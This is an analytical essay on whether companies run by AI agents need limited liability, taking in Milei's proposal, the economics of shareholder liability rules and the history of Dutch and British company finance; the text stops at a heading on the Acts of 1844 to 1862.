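# Limited liability in history and what it implies for companies run by AI agents

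## What is limited liability, and why is it claimed for companies run by AI?

Limited liability is the rule that a company's owners are not responsible for its debts beyond what they invested. If someone buys $1,000 of shares and the company fails owing millions, they can lose the $1,000, but the people the company owes cannot make that shareholder pay the rest. Nearly every large business operates under this rule, and most investors rely on it without thinking about it.

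Argentina's president, Javier Milei, wants to extend limited liability to companies that no human runs. In a Financial Times column on 4 June 2026, he and Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, proposed a new legal category, the "non-human corporation", which AI agents or robots would operate and which would not need human shareholders. An AI agent is software that carries out a task over many steps, making purchases or signing up customers along the way, without a person approving each step. In a passage quoted by The Nerve (2026), Milei wrote of limited liability for these corporations that "it is a precondition for their existence".

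Milei's model is the Dutch East India Company of 1602. He credits it with introducing limited liability, which he says "unleashed capitalism's full potential" and led to the Industrial Revolution (Buenos Aires Times, *Milei promises tech firms new laws and 'unregulated' AI in Argentina*, 2026). He repeated his promise of limited liability for firms using AI agents at the UN General Assembly in September (CNN Chile, *Milei promete ante la ONU poca regulación y beneficios fiscales*, 2026). In Delaware, the US state where a large share of American corporations register, a committee has drafted a bill that offers similar protection. Zeberkiewicz, explaining the draft to Spotlight Delaware (2026), compared the new entity to "any limited liability company", which people form so that the owners are not automatically liable for its debts.

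Milei justifies limited liability by pointing to risk. To be useful, AI agents have to exercise independent judgment in unpredictable environments, and some of those judgments will go badly. According to Weeks's newsletter account of the column, *An AI for a CEO*, the inference is that nobody will deploy the agents without a defined liability framework. That is plausible, but a defined framework need not limit liability, and much of the public argument treats the need for one as a need for the other.

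### What a company is, and four things it can have

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla buy some delivery drones together and never register anything. Legally there is no company, so the three of them own the drones and owe whatever the business owes. If they register a company, it becomes a legal person, which means it can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued under its own name. The company now owns the drones, and will still own them if Ana dies or quits.

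Suppose the three put in $60,000, $30,000 and $10,000 and have AI agents run the business day to day. They now have an AI-run company, meaning a legal entity in which AI agents make the daily decisions, with or without human owners. Its separate existence, which lawyers call legal personality, is the first of four features that people often confuse with one another.

The second is entity shielding, which the legal scholars Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire define in *Law and the Rise of the Firm* as the protection of a firm's assets from its owners' personal creditors. Ben has also borrowed to buy a house and cannot repay. His bank can go after his shares in the company, but it cannot seize the drones. The three scholars judge entity shielding more significant than limited liability, both economically and historically. The drone supplier's position shows why. Because of entity shielding, the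 supplier can sell to the company on credit after looking only at the company's books, without needing to know about Ben's mortgage.

Limited liability is a similar barrier in the opposite direction, which stops the company's creditors from taking the owners' houses and savings. The fourth feature, transferable shares, lets Carla sell her tenth of the business to a stranger without dissolving it. A standard account of company law by Armour, Hansmann and Kraakman lists five separate features of the business corporation: legal personality, limited liability, transferable shares, delegated management and ownership by investors.

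A company can have some of these features without the others, though they usually occur together and people take them for one thing. If the legislature made shareholders pay whatever debts their company cannot, Ana, Ben and Carla's company would still own its drones and sign its own contracts, and Ben's bank still could not seize the fleet. The company would have legal personality and entity shielding but not limited liability. British law already allows this in the form of the "unlimited company", though few founders choose it.

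A company can have legal personality without limited liability. Open Casebook's *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, a chapter from a free online collection of law-school texts, calls them "two sides of the same coin", but it also describes Delaware's limited liability as a default rule, which means founders can change it. A Delaware company may write into its charter that stockholders will pay its debts, and it remains a company. Pargendler (2024), in *The Fallacy of Complete Corporate Separateness*, explains the mistake well. "Separate" can mean *distinct*, so that the company has rights and duties of its own, or *insulated*, so that nobody can reach the shareholders, and lawyers who have established only the first meaning go on to assume the second.

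Milei's own defence of the plan does this. After the historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked the column, Milei replied officially in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Office of the President of Argentina, 2026). He argues that if AI-run firms are riskier than human ones, the case for legal personality gets stronger, because victims need identifiable assets to claim against. If an AI cheated him, he would rather have "a net worth against which I can establish claim" than no protection at all. This is a decent argument for legal personality and entity shielding, but it doesn't support limited liability. A company whose owners have no shield also has a net worth that victims can claim, and if that falls short they can claim the owners' money too. Delaware officials argue similarly in Fortune (2026), promising that a legal form will create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages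 can attach", which it would do with or without limited liability.

The column's best evidence for the liability claim is an American lawsuit, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that governs itself through tokens and code on a blockchain, often without registering as a legal entity. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, a federal court in California found in 2023 that such a group could count as a general partnership, the default legal form for people who do business together without registering. Partners have no limited liability. Milei calls this "precisely the wrong legal architecture" for AI, as quoted from the column in *Law, Updated, Plus Machine* (aicounsel, 2026).

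He has a point about the default. People who set up an autonomous business casually can end up with the harshest liability rule, possibly without knowing it. But a statute could protect them by offering legal personality with any of several milder rules, of which limited liability is only one. The case is also evidence against reading "precondition for their existence" literally, since bZx existed and did business without limited liability, though its members may have assumed they had it. The Argentine bill doesn't quite fit the phrase either. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), the bill's most autonomous format still needs a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

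### Who pays when the company cannot

One of the drones crashes onto a busy road, and a court awards the injured people $400,000. The company has $100,000 and no other debts. It pays out all of its money and shuts down, still owing $300,000. Whether anyone else must pay the rest depends on the liability rule.

Under *pro rata unlimited liability*, each owner owes a part of the unpaid debt in proportion to shares held, with no upper limit. Under *joint and several liability*, the partnership rule, the injured people can make any one owner pay the whole debt, and that owner must then seek repayment from the others. *Double liability* falls between limited and unlimited liability. Shareholders of a failed company lose their investment and can also be charged up to the face value, or par value, of their shares. The table assumes that the three owners paid face value for their shares and can all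 afford what they owe.

| Rule | What the owners pay on top of their lost investment | What the injured people get, out of $400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | Nothing | $100,000 |
| Double liability | Ana $60,000, Ben $30,000, Carla $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Pro rata unlimited liability | Ana $180,000, Ben $90,000, Carla $30,000 | $400,000 |
| Joint and several liability | Any one of them, up to $300,000 | $400,000 |

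The difference between the last two rows matters when an owner can't pay. If Ben has nothing, the victims go without his $90,000 under the pro rata rule. Under the joint and several rule, Ana and Carla have to cover it, and Carla, who put in $10,000, could end up paying everything.

A company can also get more money from its shareholders later without giving up limited liability. It can issue shares for which buyers pay part of the price now and promise the rest. The unpaid part is *uncalled capital*, which the company, or whoever winds it up, can demand later. The shareholder's loss is still limited, but to the full price of the shares rather than the cash already paid in.

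How much any of this matters depends on who the creditor is. A bank that lends to Ana, Ben and Carla's company is a voluntary creditor. It can charge more interest, or refuse to lend unless Ana personally guarantees the loan, in which case Ana's limited liability is gone as far as that bank is concerned. For contracts of this kind, says Open Casebook in its chapter on the subject, limited liability as a legal concept is neither necessary nor sufficient: the parties can bargain their way into it or out of it, and the legal rule just saves them the trouble. The people on the road had no such bargain. They are *involuntary creditors*, to whom the company owes money because it harmed them, and they never agreed to deal with it or set a price for the risk. Most of the serious dispute about limited liability is about them. (The casebook's example, a customer of an incorporated pizza shop, falls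 somewhere in the middle. Did buying a slice amount to consenting to the owner's limited liability?)

Limited liability protects people only as owners, so if Ana negligently wired the drone herself, the victims can sue her for that. In a few cases, courts also disregard the company and make its owners pay, which lawyers call *veil piercing*. They tend to do this when an owner has treated the company's bank account as a personal one or used the company to commit fraud. They do not usually do it just because an honest company has too little money.

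Such a company is *judgment-proof*, meaning that it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. Suppose its agents have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, perhaps by spreading a fault through other firms' computers. This is a *tail risk*, a small chance of a harm many times larger than the company's assets. The harm averages $100,000 a year, but the owners can lose only the $100,000 in the company, so their own average loss is $10 a year. If they care only about money, they won't spend $1,000 a year on a precaution that would remove the danger. Economists call this *moral hazard*, which is taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss.

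Unlimited liability would not cure this by itself. Ana, Ben and Carla do not have $1 billion either.

### Three premises

Milei's claim compresses an argument that needs each of these steps:

1. Large investment pooled from many people needs limited liability.
2. AI-run companies need that kind of investment.
3. The benefits are worth the harm that the rule shifts onto others.

The first premise is old, and Milei relies on it when he brings up 1602. Matt Scherer, a lawyer who applied it to AI a decade ago, explains the mechanism in *Digital Analogues (Part 2)* (Scherer, 2016). Before companies had limited liability, he writes, a successful plaintiff could go after everything an owner had, so investors stayed out unless they could closely control the business. Only a handful of people can closely control one business, so companies had few owners and could not raise enough for expensive ventures.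 Each step sounds reasonable, and if the argument is right, big enterprises should have been short of money where shareholders stayed liable, which can be checked against the historical record. According to aicounsel's summary, even the column acknowledges that critics in the Dutch company's day warned that the rule would let the wealthy gamble with a limited downside.

Much less work has gone into the second premise. Ana, Ben and Carla needed $100,000. A software business that rents its computing power might need far less, while an AI-run company that builds its own data centres would need far more. Milei says in his reply to Harari that AI seems to lower barriers to entry, and that economic theory then suggests firms will be smaller. That counts against the premise, and small firms with a few owners are the ones that managed without limited liability in Scherer's story. Milei's plan also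 permits companies with no shareholders. Limited liability protects owners, and these companies have none. If it does anything in such a case, it protects whoever set the company up or profits from it in some other way.

Scherer offers a reason that does not depend on investors. American law generally makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer took every care. A learning system keeps changing after its maker sells it, so makers who fear paying for behaviour they could not foresee will restrict how much their systems can learn. Scherer therefore thinks it might eventually make sense to recognise AI systems as separate legal persons and limit the liability of their designers, manufacturers and owners. This would go well beyond ordinary limited liability, which has never protected engineers from liability for their own designs.

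Scholars disagree about the third premise. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", companies through which AI agents would act so that every agent's conduct can be traced to an entity with assets, and it defends limited liability for them. It argues that making a human pay for a harm deters nothing if no human could practicably have prevented it. It also argues that people will not bother to put their agents inside A-corps without a reward, and that limited liability would provide one, much as ordinary limited liability subsidises entrepreneurship.

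The deterrence point seems to me too quick, because someone who must pay even for unpreventable accidents may still decide to run fewer agents, or to keep them away from the work where accidents are worst. The subsidy comes from the involuntary creditors, not the treasury, and the argument in *How to Count AIs* would need them to get enough in return. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) describes the bad outcome, in which the people and companies who profit from an AI escape liability and the injured are left with "empty remedies against assetless AI defendants". That paper accepts that compulsory insurance or human oversight could close the gap, though this would require substantial changes to existing law. *How to Count AIs* does not treat limited liability as a precondition of anything, and accepts that experience may show that more of the liability should pass through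 to the owners.

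## Why might investors need limited liability?

Scherer's story, in which investors avoid any business they cannot closely control, is a short version of an argument that lawyers and economists developed between the 1960s and the 1980s. *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985) gives the fullest statement of it, building on articles by Henry Manne (1967) and by Halpern, Trebilcock and Turnbull (1980). The argument has several parts, and some of them count against only one kind of unlimited liability.

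Suppose a company raises $1 million by selling shares to 100 people at $10,000 each, and borrows another $1 million from a bank. The business goes badly and closes with $200,000 left. The bank takes that, and the company still owes it $800,000.

The shareholders lose their $1 million under every rule. Under limited liability they lose nothing more, and the bank absorbs the $800,000. Under the pro rata rule each of them owes another $8,000. Double liability gives the same result here, because $8,000 is less than the $10,000 face value of each holding. Under joint and several liability the bank can collect the full $800,000 from any one shareholder, and it will pick someone who can pay, such as Dana, who has $5 million. Dana can ask the other 99 for $8,000 each, but if they have no money, she loses $810,000 in total, including her original $10,000 investment.

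### What limited liability saves investors

Most shareholders know little about the companies they own and leave them to managers. The more they stand to lose, the more closely they will watch those managers. Easterbrook and Fischel argue that beyond some level the extra watching isn't worth the effort, especially if 100 people are studying the same accounts. Dana might glance at the annual report with $10,000 at stake, but with $810,000 at stake she will want to sit in on meetings. Under the pro rata rule she stands to lose $18,000 in a failure like this one, so she would watch only slightly more closely than she does now.

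Under joint and several liability, she may also need to watch the other shareholders. Suppose that one of them, Eli, is as rich as Dana and the other 98 have nothing. Dana and Eli would pay $400,000 each. If Eli then sells his shares to a student with no savings, Dana's potential bill doubles, although she has done nothing and the company is no riskier. She therefore has a reason to investigate new buyers or insist on a right to refuse them. Under the pro rata rule she has no such reason, because she owes $8,000 whoever holds the other shares.

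Halpern, Trebilcock and Turnbull applied the same reasoning to share prices. Suppose the company has a 1 in 20 chance each year of failing in this way. If Dana is the only shareholder with money, joint and several liability costs her an average of $40,000 a year, four times what she paid for the shares. It costs the student nothing, because the bank cannot collect from someone with no money. The two will never agree on what a share is worth, and a stock exchange is hard to run without a common price. Shares should also move towards people like the student, who have the least to lose. Under the pro rata rule, the average cost is $400 a year for anyone who can afford the $8,000, so a single price can exist.

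Easterbrook and Fischel add that a single share price gives managers a reason to run the company well. If they run it badly, its shares become cheap, and someone can buy them up and replace the managers. Under unlimited liability, the buyer would also take on the sellers' liability, and buyers tend to be richer than sellers, so they would have more to lose. The pro rata rule only partly solves this, since a buyer of all 100 holdings would owe the full $800,000.

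Manne's contribution was about diversification, spreading money over many companies so that no single failure matters much. Suppose someone with $500,000 puts $10,000 into each of 50 companies like this one. One failure costs 2% of the total under limited liability and 3.6% under the pro rata rule, but under joint and several liability it could take everything. If each company has a 2% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one of the 50 fails is about 64%. Under joint and several liability, buying shares in more companies therefore makes the investor less safe, so it is sensible to hold only one or two and watch them closely. Managers who know this would turn down risky projects that are worth doing on average, because their shareholders could not afford a failure.

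So the joint and several rule causes almost all of the problems with fellow shareholders and with prices, and most of the problem with diversification. People on both sides of the debate have long known this. Hansmann and Kraakman wrote in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) that virtually every writer on the subject, including Manne as well as Halpern and his colleagues, had pointed out that a pro rata rule is cheaper. But many conclusions about "unlimited liability" come from the harsher joint and several rule.

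Easterbrook and Fischel acknowledge that futures markets work well even though traders regularly risk more than they put down. Futures are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date, and these markets work because brokers and clearing houses guarantee the trades. They argue that companies could buy similar protection for their shareholders up to a point, but that no insurer would cover every bankruptcy. Companies fail together in a slump, managers with complete cover would take wild risks, and the insurer might go bust too.

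They also accept that most of these benefits disappear in companies with a handful of owners. In a business like Ana, Ben and Carla's, the owners usually run the company, rarely sell their shares and have not spread their savings across many investments. An AI-run company with three owners is an odd case because it has few shareholders but none of them manages it.

### When the creditor can charge for the risk

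Limited liability moves the $800,000 loss to the bank, and the bank knows this before it lends. With a 1 in 20 chance of losing $800,000 each year, the bank loses $40,000 a year on average, so it will want about that much in extra interest, which comes out of the shareholders' profits. Under the pro rata rule, the bank would drop the extra charge, and the 100 shareholders would each lose $400 a year on average, or $40,000 in total.

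Easterbrook and Fischel think the choice of liability rule matters even to those who lend or sell to the company on agreed terms. Limited liability saves shareholders the work of checking how rich the other shareholders are, and a bank has no matching work because it doesn't need to care how rich the company's other lenders are. A bank that lends to many firms in one industry may also judge a new factory better than a small shareholder can. And when shareholders and lenders are both cautious, sharing the risk between them is better than putting nearly all of it on one side.

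These advantages are modest. On whether the legal rule matters, the two of them write, "The answer is yes, but probably not much," since companies could get much the same result by contract. In a footnote, they make an exception for the nineteenth century, when insurance markets were much less developed. They do not doubt that limited liability was crucial to the growth of large companies then.

One piece of evidence for limited liability is that it has survived. Lenders often get around it by requiring personal guarantees from the owners of small companies but rarely ask for them at large ones, which suggests that limited liability suits both sides there. This seems right for big loans to big companies. Cheng (2014), in *An Economic Analysis of Limited Shareholder Liability in Contractual Claims*, disagrees about companies with few owners. He argues that a chance to negotiate is not enough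 by itself to justify the rule, and that unlimited liability would reduce monitoring costs and allocate risk better in those companies.

### When the creditor never agreed to anything

Suppose a company has $200,000 of assets, and its work earns $30,000 a year but has a 1 in 20 chance each year of doing $1 million of damage to its neighbours. The damage averages $50,000 a year, so the work does more harm than good. But the owners can lose only the $200,000, which averages $10,000 a year, so they still gain an average of $20,000 a year. The neighbours bear an average of $40,000 a year in uncompensated damage.

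The $40,000 is the same sum the bank charged for, but the neighbours are involuntary creditors, so the reasoning about interest rates does not apply to them. The survival of limited liability is not evidence that it suits them either, because they have no contract in which to reject it.

Easterbrook and Fischel call this a "real cost of limited liability", but argue that companies reduce it by buying insurance for their own reasons. Bankruptcy damages managers' careers, and they can't spread that risk the way shareholders can spread their money over many companies. Managers therefore want the company to insure against large claims, even for more than the company is worth. The insurer then charges more for dangerous work, as the bank did.

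This argument has limits, some of which they point out. Insurance policies exclude very large losses, and a company facing enormous claims may find it cheaper to pay its managers extra for the risk and keep little money in the business. The argument also relies on managers who fear for their careers, and an AI-run company may have no such managers.

In 1990, an Aetna underwriter told Hansmann and Kraakman that about a third of the insurer's ordinary business policies had limits of around $300,000 per accident, and another third around $500,000. Only about 100 claims a year, across some 350,000 policies, reached the limit. This figure probably misses many cases in which the harm was larger than the policy would cover, because a victim who knows that a company has little beyond its insurance will often settle for less than the limit.

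### Hansmann and Kraakman's alternative

Hansmann and Kraakman propose keeping limited liability as the normal rule for debts to lenders, suppliers and anyone else who knowingly accepts the risk. For torts, meaning wrongful harms for which a court can award damages, shareholders would be liable without limit, each in proportion to their shareholding.

In one example, a fire at a hotel company does $200 million more damage than the company can pay for. A wealthy investor who owns 5% would owe $10 million, and the victims would probably not recover the other $190 million, because the two hoteliers who own the rest have little money.

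The pro rata rule removes most of the objections that Easterbrook and Fischel raise. Shareholders don't need to investigate one another. Shares are worth about the same to everyone, though slightly more to people whom a large bill would bankrupt, since they would not pay all of it. Investors can still diversify, though they may need to own shares in more companies than they do today or buy into a fund.

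The usual fear is that unlimited liability could bankrupt an ordinary person with a few shares. Hansmann and Kraakman think that even a catastrophic judgment is unlikely to exceed a listed company's value by more than about five times. Someone with $5,000 of a $100,000 portfolio in such a company would lose $25,000, which is painful but comparable to a bad year in the market. They also point out that drivers accept unlimited liability for accidents, and hardly anyone gives up driving because of it.

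Hansmann and Kraakman's reassurance depends heavily on the multiple being only five. The drone company, with $100,000 of assets and a small chance of causing $1 billion of damage, has a multiple of 10,000, so someone holding $5,000 of its shares would owe $50 million if that damage occurred. Hansmann and Kraakman were thinking about large listed companies in 1991, and their reassurance does not extend to small companies that can do enormous harm.

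There is also the question of which shareholders pay, since shares change hands every day. If the law charged whoever held them when the harm happened, courts would have a terrible time with something like asbestos, which injures people over decades. If it charged whoever held them on the day of the judgment, everyone would sell first. Hansmann and Kraakman would fix liability on the people who hold shares at the earliest of three moments:

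- when victims file their claims
- when managers learn that claims are very likely
- when the company dissolves without a successor that takes on its debts

After that date, people can buy the shares without taking on the old claims.

A court or a bankruptcy trustee would collect the money from shareholders. Trustees already pursue hundreds or thousands of debtors for failed companies, and Hansmann and Kraakman would add the cost of collection to the bill of any shareholder who contested the claim and lost. LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, thinks collection is the weak point. He says a pro rata rule would require thousands of lawsuits, and proposes making the people who control a company liable instead, which would usually require only one. This would spare passive shareholders entirely, so even opposition to limited liability as strong as LoPucki's doesn't require putting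 small investors at risk.

Hansmann and Kraakman acknowledge some drawbacks. Large stakes in dangerous companies would become less attractive, so fewer investors would hold enough shares to discipline the managers, which they call arguably a real social cost. Owners would also try harder to avoid liability, for instance by passing shares to people with no money. Shares in hazardous businesses would be cheaper, but that is the purpose of the rule, since a company worth owning only because its neighbours bear the losses should have trouble raising money.

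### What each side should expect to find in history

If investors need limited liability, places without it should look different from places with it. The table lists what each side's reasoning predicts. The predictions in the left column are strongest where shareholders were jointly and severally liable, and weaker for pro rata and double liability.

| | If large companies need limited liability | If pro rata liability is good enough |
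|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Unlimited liability lowers share prices by more than lenders gain in safety. Rich and poor buyers value the same share differently. | Share prices fall by roughly what creditors gain. Everyone faces about the same price. |
| Trading | Few people trade, and companies vet the buyers. | People trade about as much as they do under limited liability. |
| Company formation | Founders raise less money or move to places with limited liability. New companies surge when the law changes. | There is no general shortage of companies, though fewer form in dangerous trades. |
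| Who holds the shares | Small groups who know each other hold them, or people with nothing to lose. | Ownership is wide and includes rich people, with fewer large stakes in risky companies. |

A fall in share prices alone doesn't settle the debate, since both sides expect one. It would be more useful to know whether shareholders lose more than creditors gain, but that is hard to measure in old records. Trading and ownership are easier to check. *Does Limited Liability Matter?* (2011) uses nineteenth-century British banks to test whether liability rules affected how easily people could trade shares.

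The test would also tell us more if companies with many shareholders did well under joint and several liability than if they did badly. Success would seriously weaken the claim that they need limited liability, especially if it came in the nineteenth century, when Easterbrook and Fischel think limited liability mattered most. If the companies did badly, Hansmann and Kraakman could reply that they never proposed joint and several liability. Small family firms don't test the theory, however many there are, because the theory is about companies with many passive owners.

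Most of the evidence concerns money that companies had borrowed. Hansmann and Kraakman presume that harms large enough to bankrupt a listed company were rare before the twentieth century. The older record can therefore show whether people would buy shares that might make them liable for a company's debts, but it is much weaker evidence of whether that liability made companies more careful. A survey chapter on FindLaw, a legal reference site, found only a few examples of limited and unlimited liability operating side by side, and described the evidence on the effects of limited liability as "extremely limited".

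The historian Robert Hessen doubts that limited liability could have attracted many outside investors. He writes that telling people they can lose everything they put in, but no more, is "hardly a persuasive sales pitch". Founders often gave shares as a bonus to people who bought the company's bonds, which were safer, and wealthy locals sometimes bought shares as a favour to their town. If he is right, introducing limited liability should not have brought in many new shareholders unless something else changed at the same time.

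## How did Dutch and British companies raise capital before limited liability was general?

Milei's example is the Dutch East India Company of 1602, but Dutch merchants were raising money for voyages to Asia before then. Between 1595 and 1601 they sent 66 ships from Amsterdam, Middelburg and Rotterdam, with a separate partnership for each expedition. According to *An Admiralty for Asia* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2010), the partners were jointly and severally liable for the partnership's debts. Investors still took part, and merchants who put money into all the Amsterdam expeditions earned an average of 27% a year, which encouraged people to reinvest their profits in the next voyage.

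Their risk was smaller than the rule suggests, because the merchants who managed an expedition preferred to buy supplies on their own credit, so the partnership itself owed little. This practice also limited how much an expedition could borrow.

### What the Dutch company promised its investors

In 1602 the Dutch government merged these ventures into one company with a 21-year monopoly on trade with Asia. Its charter, translated in Reynders's *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company* (2009), let any resident invest as much or as little as they liked, pay in three instalments, and take the money out after ten years. Investors put in about 6.4 million guilders. The charter has no clause on what shareholders would owe if the company could not pay its debts. The closest clause protects the directors and their property from claims over employees' wages.

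In 2010 Gelderblom and his colleagues read that clause as freeing the directors from all the company's debts. They changed their minds after finding some of the company's old bonds, in which directors pledged their own persons and goods as security. *The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker 2013) gives their revised account, and their 2012 working paper of the same title gives the details. In 1611, for instance, the Middelburg directors were badly late with their import duties. The authorities could have seized the company's goods but instead threatened to jail the directors for debt.

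The directors escaped this liability in stages. In 1617 they signed a contract guaranteeing the debts jointly, with each local branch answering for its share, so that no director carried a loan alone. Debt reached about 5 million guilders by May 1620 and more than 8 million by March 1623, exceeding what the shareholders had paid in. In 1622 the Middelburg branch began issuing bonds signed by a bookkeeper, without the personal pledge. Buyers in Amsterdam seem to have wondered who was liable for them. In October 1623, 21 years after the company opened, the Amsterdam directors gave themselves limited liability by resolving that nobody who signed a bond was personally liable and that future bonds should state this.

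The liability of ordinary shareholders, who had no part in management, is less clear. Gelderblom and his colleagues write that it was limited from the outset. Harris (2020), in *A new understanding of the history of limited liability*, replies that nobody ever defined it, in the charter or anywhere else. The question did not arise while the directors were liable for the debts, and later the state backed the company. When the company became insolvent in 1799, the Dutch government took over its debts and colonies.

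Harris seems right that there was no rule of limited liability, though shareholders may well have assumed that they could lose only what they had put in. This makes little difference to Milei's argument. The 1602 charter included a monopoly, a ten-year limit and a claim to dividends, but no promise of limited liability.

Milei's best support in the Dutch records comes from the company's borrowing. The company needed large loans for its conquests in the spice islands, and Gelderblom and colleagues argue that directors were unlikely to take on such debts personally without some safeguard. But the safeguard the directors adopted in 1617 was the joint guarantee, and they were still liable when the debt passed 5 million guilders.

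The company had also tried insurance. In 1613 it paid a 5% premium for a guarantee that the fleet leaving that spring would bring in at least 3.2 million guilders. Existing shareholders provided more than 95% of the guarantee. They had agreed to a possible second payment on top of their investment, up to a fixed maximum, which is close to uncalled capital. The fleet probably fell short, but the company didn't collect, perhaps because it still owed many of the same people dividends. The English East India Company bought similar contracts between 1636 and 1643. Gelderblom and his colleagues think it did so to protect its shareholders, whom they describe as having unlimited liability.

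The law did give the Dutch company a way to hold on to its shareholders' money. *Legal Innovations, Long-term Investments and the Birth of the Corporation* (Dari-Mattiacci, 2017) explains that partners could promise to leave their capital in a business for years, but could not enforce the promise against one another. The company's charter locked the capital in for ten years, and in 1612 the government allowed the company to skip the repayment due that year. Isaac Le Maire, a former director, had protested in 1609 that skipping it would be illegal and unfair to shareholders.

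Permanent capital let the Dutch pay for forts and for a fleet that stayed in Asia, which reached 100 ships by the end of the century. The English company kept raising money in successive rounds until 1657, and fell behind. *The Emergence of the Corporate Form* (2017), which Dari-Mattiacci wrote with Gelderblom, Jonker and Enrico Perotti, argues that the other features of the corporation followed once capital was permanent. This compares only two companies, under very different governments, so it is limited evidence. Still, if one legal invention of the period deserves the credit Milei gives to limited liability, permanent capital is a better candidate.

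### Raising money in Britain without incorporation

In Britain before 1844, a business could become a corporation only by royal charter or Act of Parliament, and both were hard to get. The Bubble Act of 1720, passed during the speculative mania known as the South Sea Bubble, made the alternatives riskier by banning businesses from acting as corporations or issuing transferable shares without legal authority. It stayed in force until 1825.

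Harris notes that the Act did not ban businesses from pretending to have limited liability. If promoters had been using it to sell shares, Parliament would presumably have banned that too. The jurist William Blackstone also left limited liability out when he listed the powers of a corporation in 1765, and a search of digitised books found no use of the phrase before 1773.

Another explanation is that people thought limited liability was too obvious to mention. Eighteenth-century incorporating Acts rarely covered shareholders' liability because many people assumed that protection came with incorporation, according to a Reviews in History review of *Shareholder Democracies*, a book on early British companies. A 1671 judgment had already implied that creditors could not collect from a corporation's members if the corporation had no power to demand more money from them. Watson (2025), in *The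 Foundations of Shareholder Capitalism*, concludes that courts consistently kept a company's capital separate before any statute limited liability. Harris attributes all this to legal personality, arguing that because the debts belonged to the corporation, nobody thought to ask about the shareholders.

The question of shareholder liability also rarely came up, because creditors had no ordinary procedure for closing an insolvent corporation and dividing up what was left. The York Buildings Company, for example, got into trouble after speculating in 1720. Its creditors fought over it in court for a century, and Parliament dissolved it in 1829.

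Promoters who could not get a charter or an Act often used a *deed of settlement*, a contract among all the investors that set out the share capital, the voting rules and the directors' powers. The business was not a legal person and could not own property, so trustees held it for the investors. Investors could transfer their shares on the terms set out in the deed. The company resembled a corporation, but courts applied partnership law to it, so shareholders were personally liable for its debts.

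Insurance companies tried to limit their shareholders' liability by contract. They wrote clauses into their deeds and policies that limited a policyholder's claim on shareholders to the unpaid part of their shares. Suppose an insurer has sold £50 shares and the holders have paid £5 on each. After a great fire, the policyholders can collect up to another £45 per share. But the clauses bind only people who have agreed to them. A stationer who supplied the insurer with paper under a contract without such a clause can pursue the shareholders for the whole bill. A passer-by run over by the insurer's fire engine has no contract with the insurer and can pursue them for the full damages. Harris confirms that shareholders were fully exposed to claims for wrongful harm.

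As further precautions, some companies restricted where subscribers could live, let directors choose who could invest, or banned the sale of shares that were not fully paid. Under many deeds, the company would dissolve if losses reached a set level. People who sold their shares stayed liable for losses from the time they had held them.

Easterbrook and Fischel's theory predicts that companies will vet share buyers under joint and several liability, so this vetting counts in its favour. But directors also wanted shareholders who would pay their remaining instalments, which would have been a reason to vet buyers under any liability rule.

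### How many companies, and which ones

The largest survey of these companies, Freeman, Pearson and Taylor's *Shareholder democracies* (2012), draws on the founding documents of 514 companies in Britain and Ireland from 1720 to 1844. About 45% were unincorporated, and the proportion rose over the period. Hilt (2012), in *Review of Shareholder Democracies*, reports that the sample probably covers about a third of all such companies. He also warns that documents from larger firms, or those organised in particular ways, may have been more likely to survive. Very little information remains about how the companies performed, so the survey cannot show whether unincorporated ones grew more slowly or failed sooner.

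Harris, drawing on his book *Industrializing English Law* (2000), counts 24 joint-stock companies (companies with capital divided into shares) in 1740, 61 in 1811 and 216 in 1834. If the 514 companies counted by Freeman and his colleagues are a third of the total, there must have been about 1,500 over the whole period. This is far more than 216, partly because Harris counts companies in existence at one date, while Freeman and his colleagues include companies that closed during the 124 years they cover. The capital that shareholders had promised also grew before limited liability was generally available, from £20 million in 1760 to £90 million in 1810 and £240 million in 1844.

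However, much of that money went into companies that had incorporated. From 1766 Parliament passed at least 122 Acts to incorporate canal companies, which had raised more than £17 million by 1814. The biggest, the Grand Junction Canal, needed £1.8 million. A canal company was a legal person, and in practice its shareholders were liable only for the unpaid part of their shares. Later Acts stated this explicitly, and by the 1840s, when Parliament was incorporating railways in large numbers, clauses limiting liability were universal. So the British projects that needed the most money from strangers had something very close to limited liability, which fits Easterbrook and Fischel's argument.

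Towards the end of the eighteenth century, some promoters also told Parliament that limited liability was essential to their plans, though anyone asking for that privilege would say so. A trader's handbook of 1804, which was not written to win that privilege, described people as seeking incorporation "principally for the purpose of exempting the shareholders from any responsibility as partners". This suggests that by then the protection was a large part of what people wanted from incorporation.

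Canal shareholders still risked a good deal more than they first paid. A company might collect only 10% of the price of its shares at the start and leave the other 90% as uncalled capital, which shareholders could later have to pay to finish the canal or repay creditors.

Harris does not count this as limited liability "in the modern sense", because creditors could still pursue shareholders' private money. This is partly why he concludes that modern limited liability is less than a hundred years old. Under the definition used here, a shareholder who owes only the unpaid price of the shares does have limited liability, so his disagreement with other historians is partly about definitions. But he does show that, for a long time, investors bought shares knowing that they might have to pay several times what they had already put in.

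Factories were different again. Most manufacturers were partnerships or family firms that grew by reinvesting their profits, and their owners were liable without limit.

Britain's industrial growth before 1855 does not settle whether companies needed limited liability to raise capital from passive investors. The canals and railways had many passive investors, but those investors had limited liability or something near it. The factories had unlimited liability but very few passive investors. Only the unincorporated companies combined many passive investors with unlimited liability. They were numerous, and in the surviving sample they became more common over time, which is evidence against the idea that investors would refuse to put money into them. But promoters often used this form because they could not get an Act of Parliament, and nobody knows how much more they might have raised with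 one.

### The Acts of 1844 to 1862

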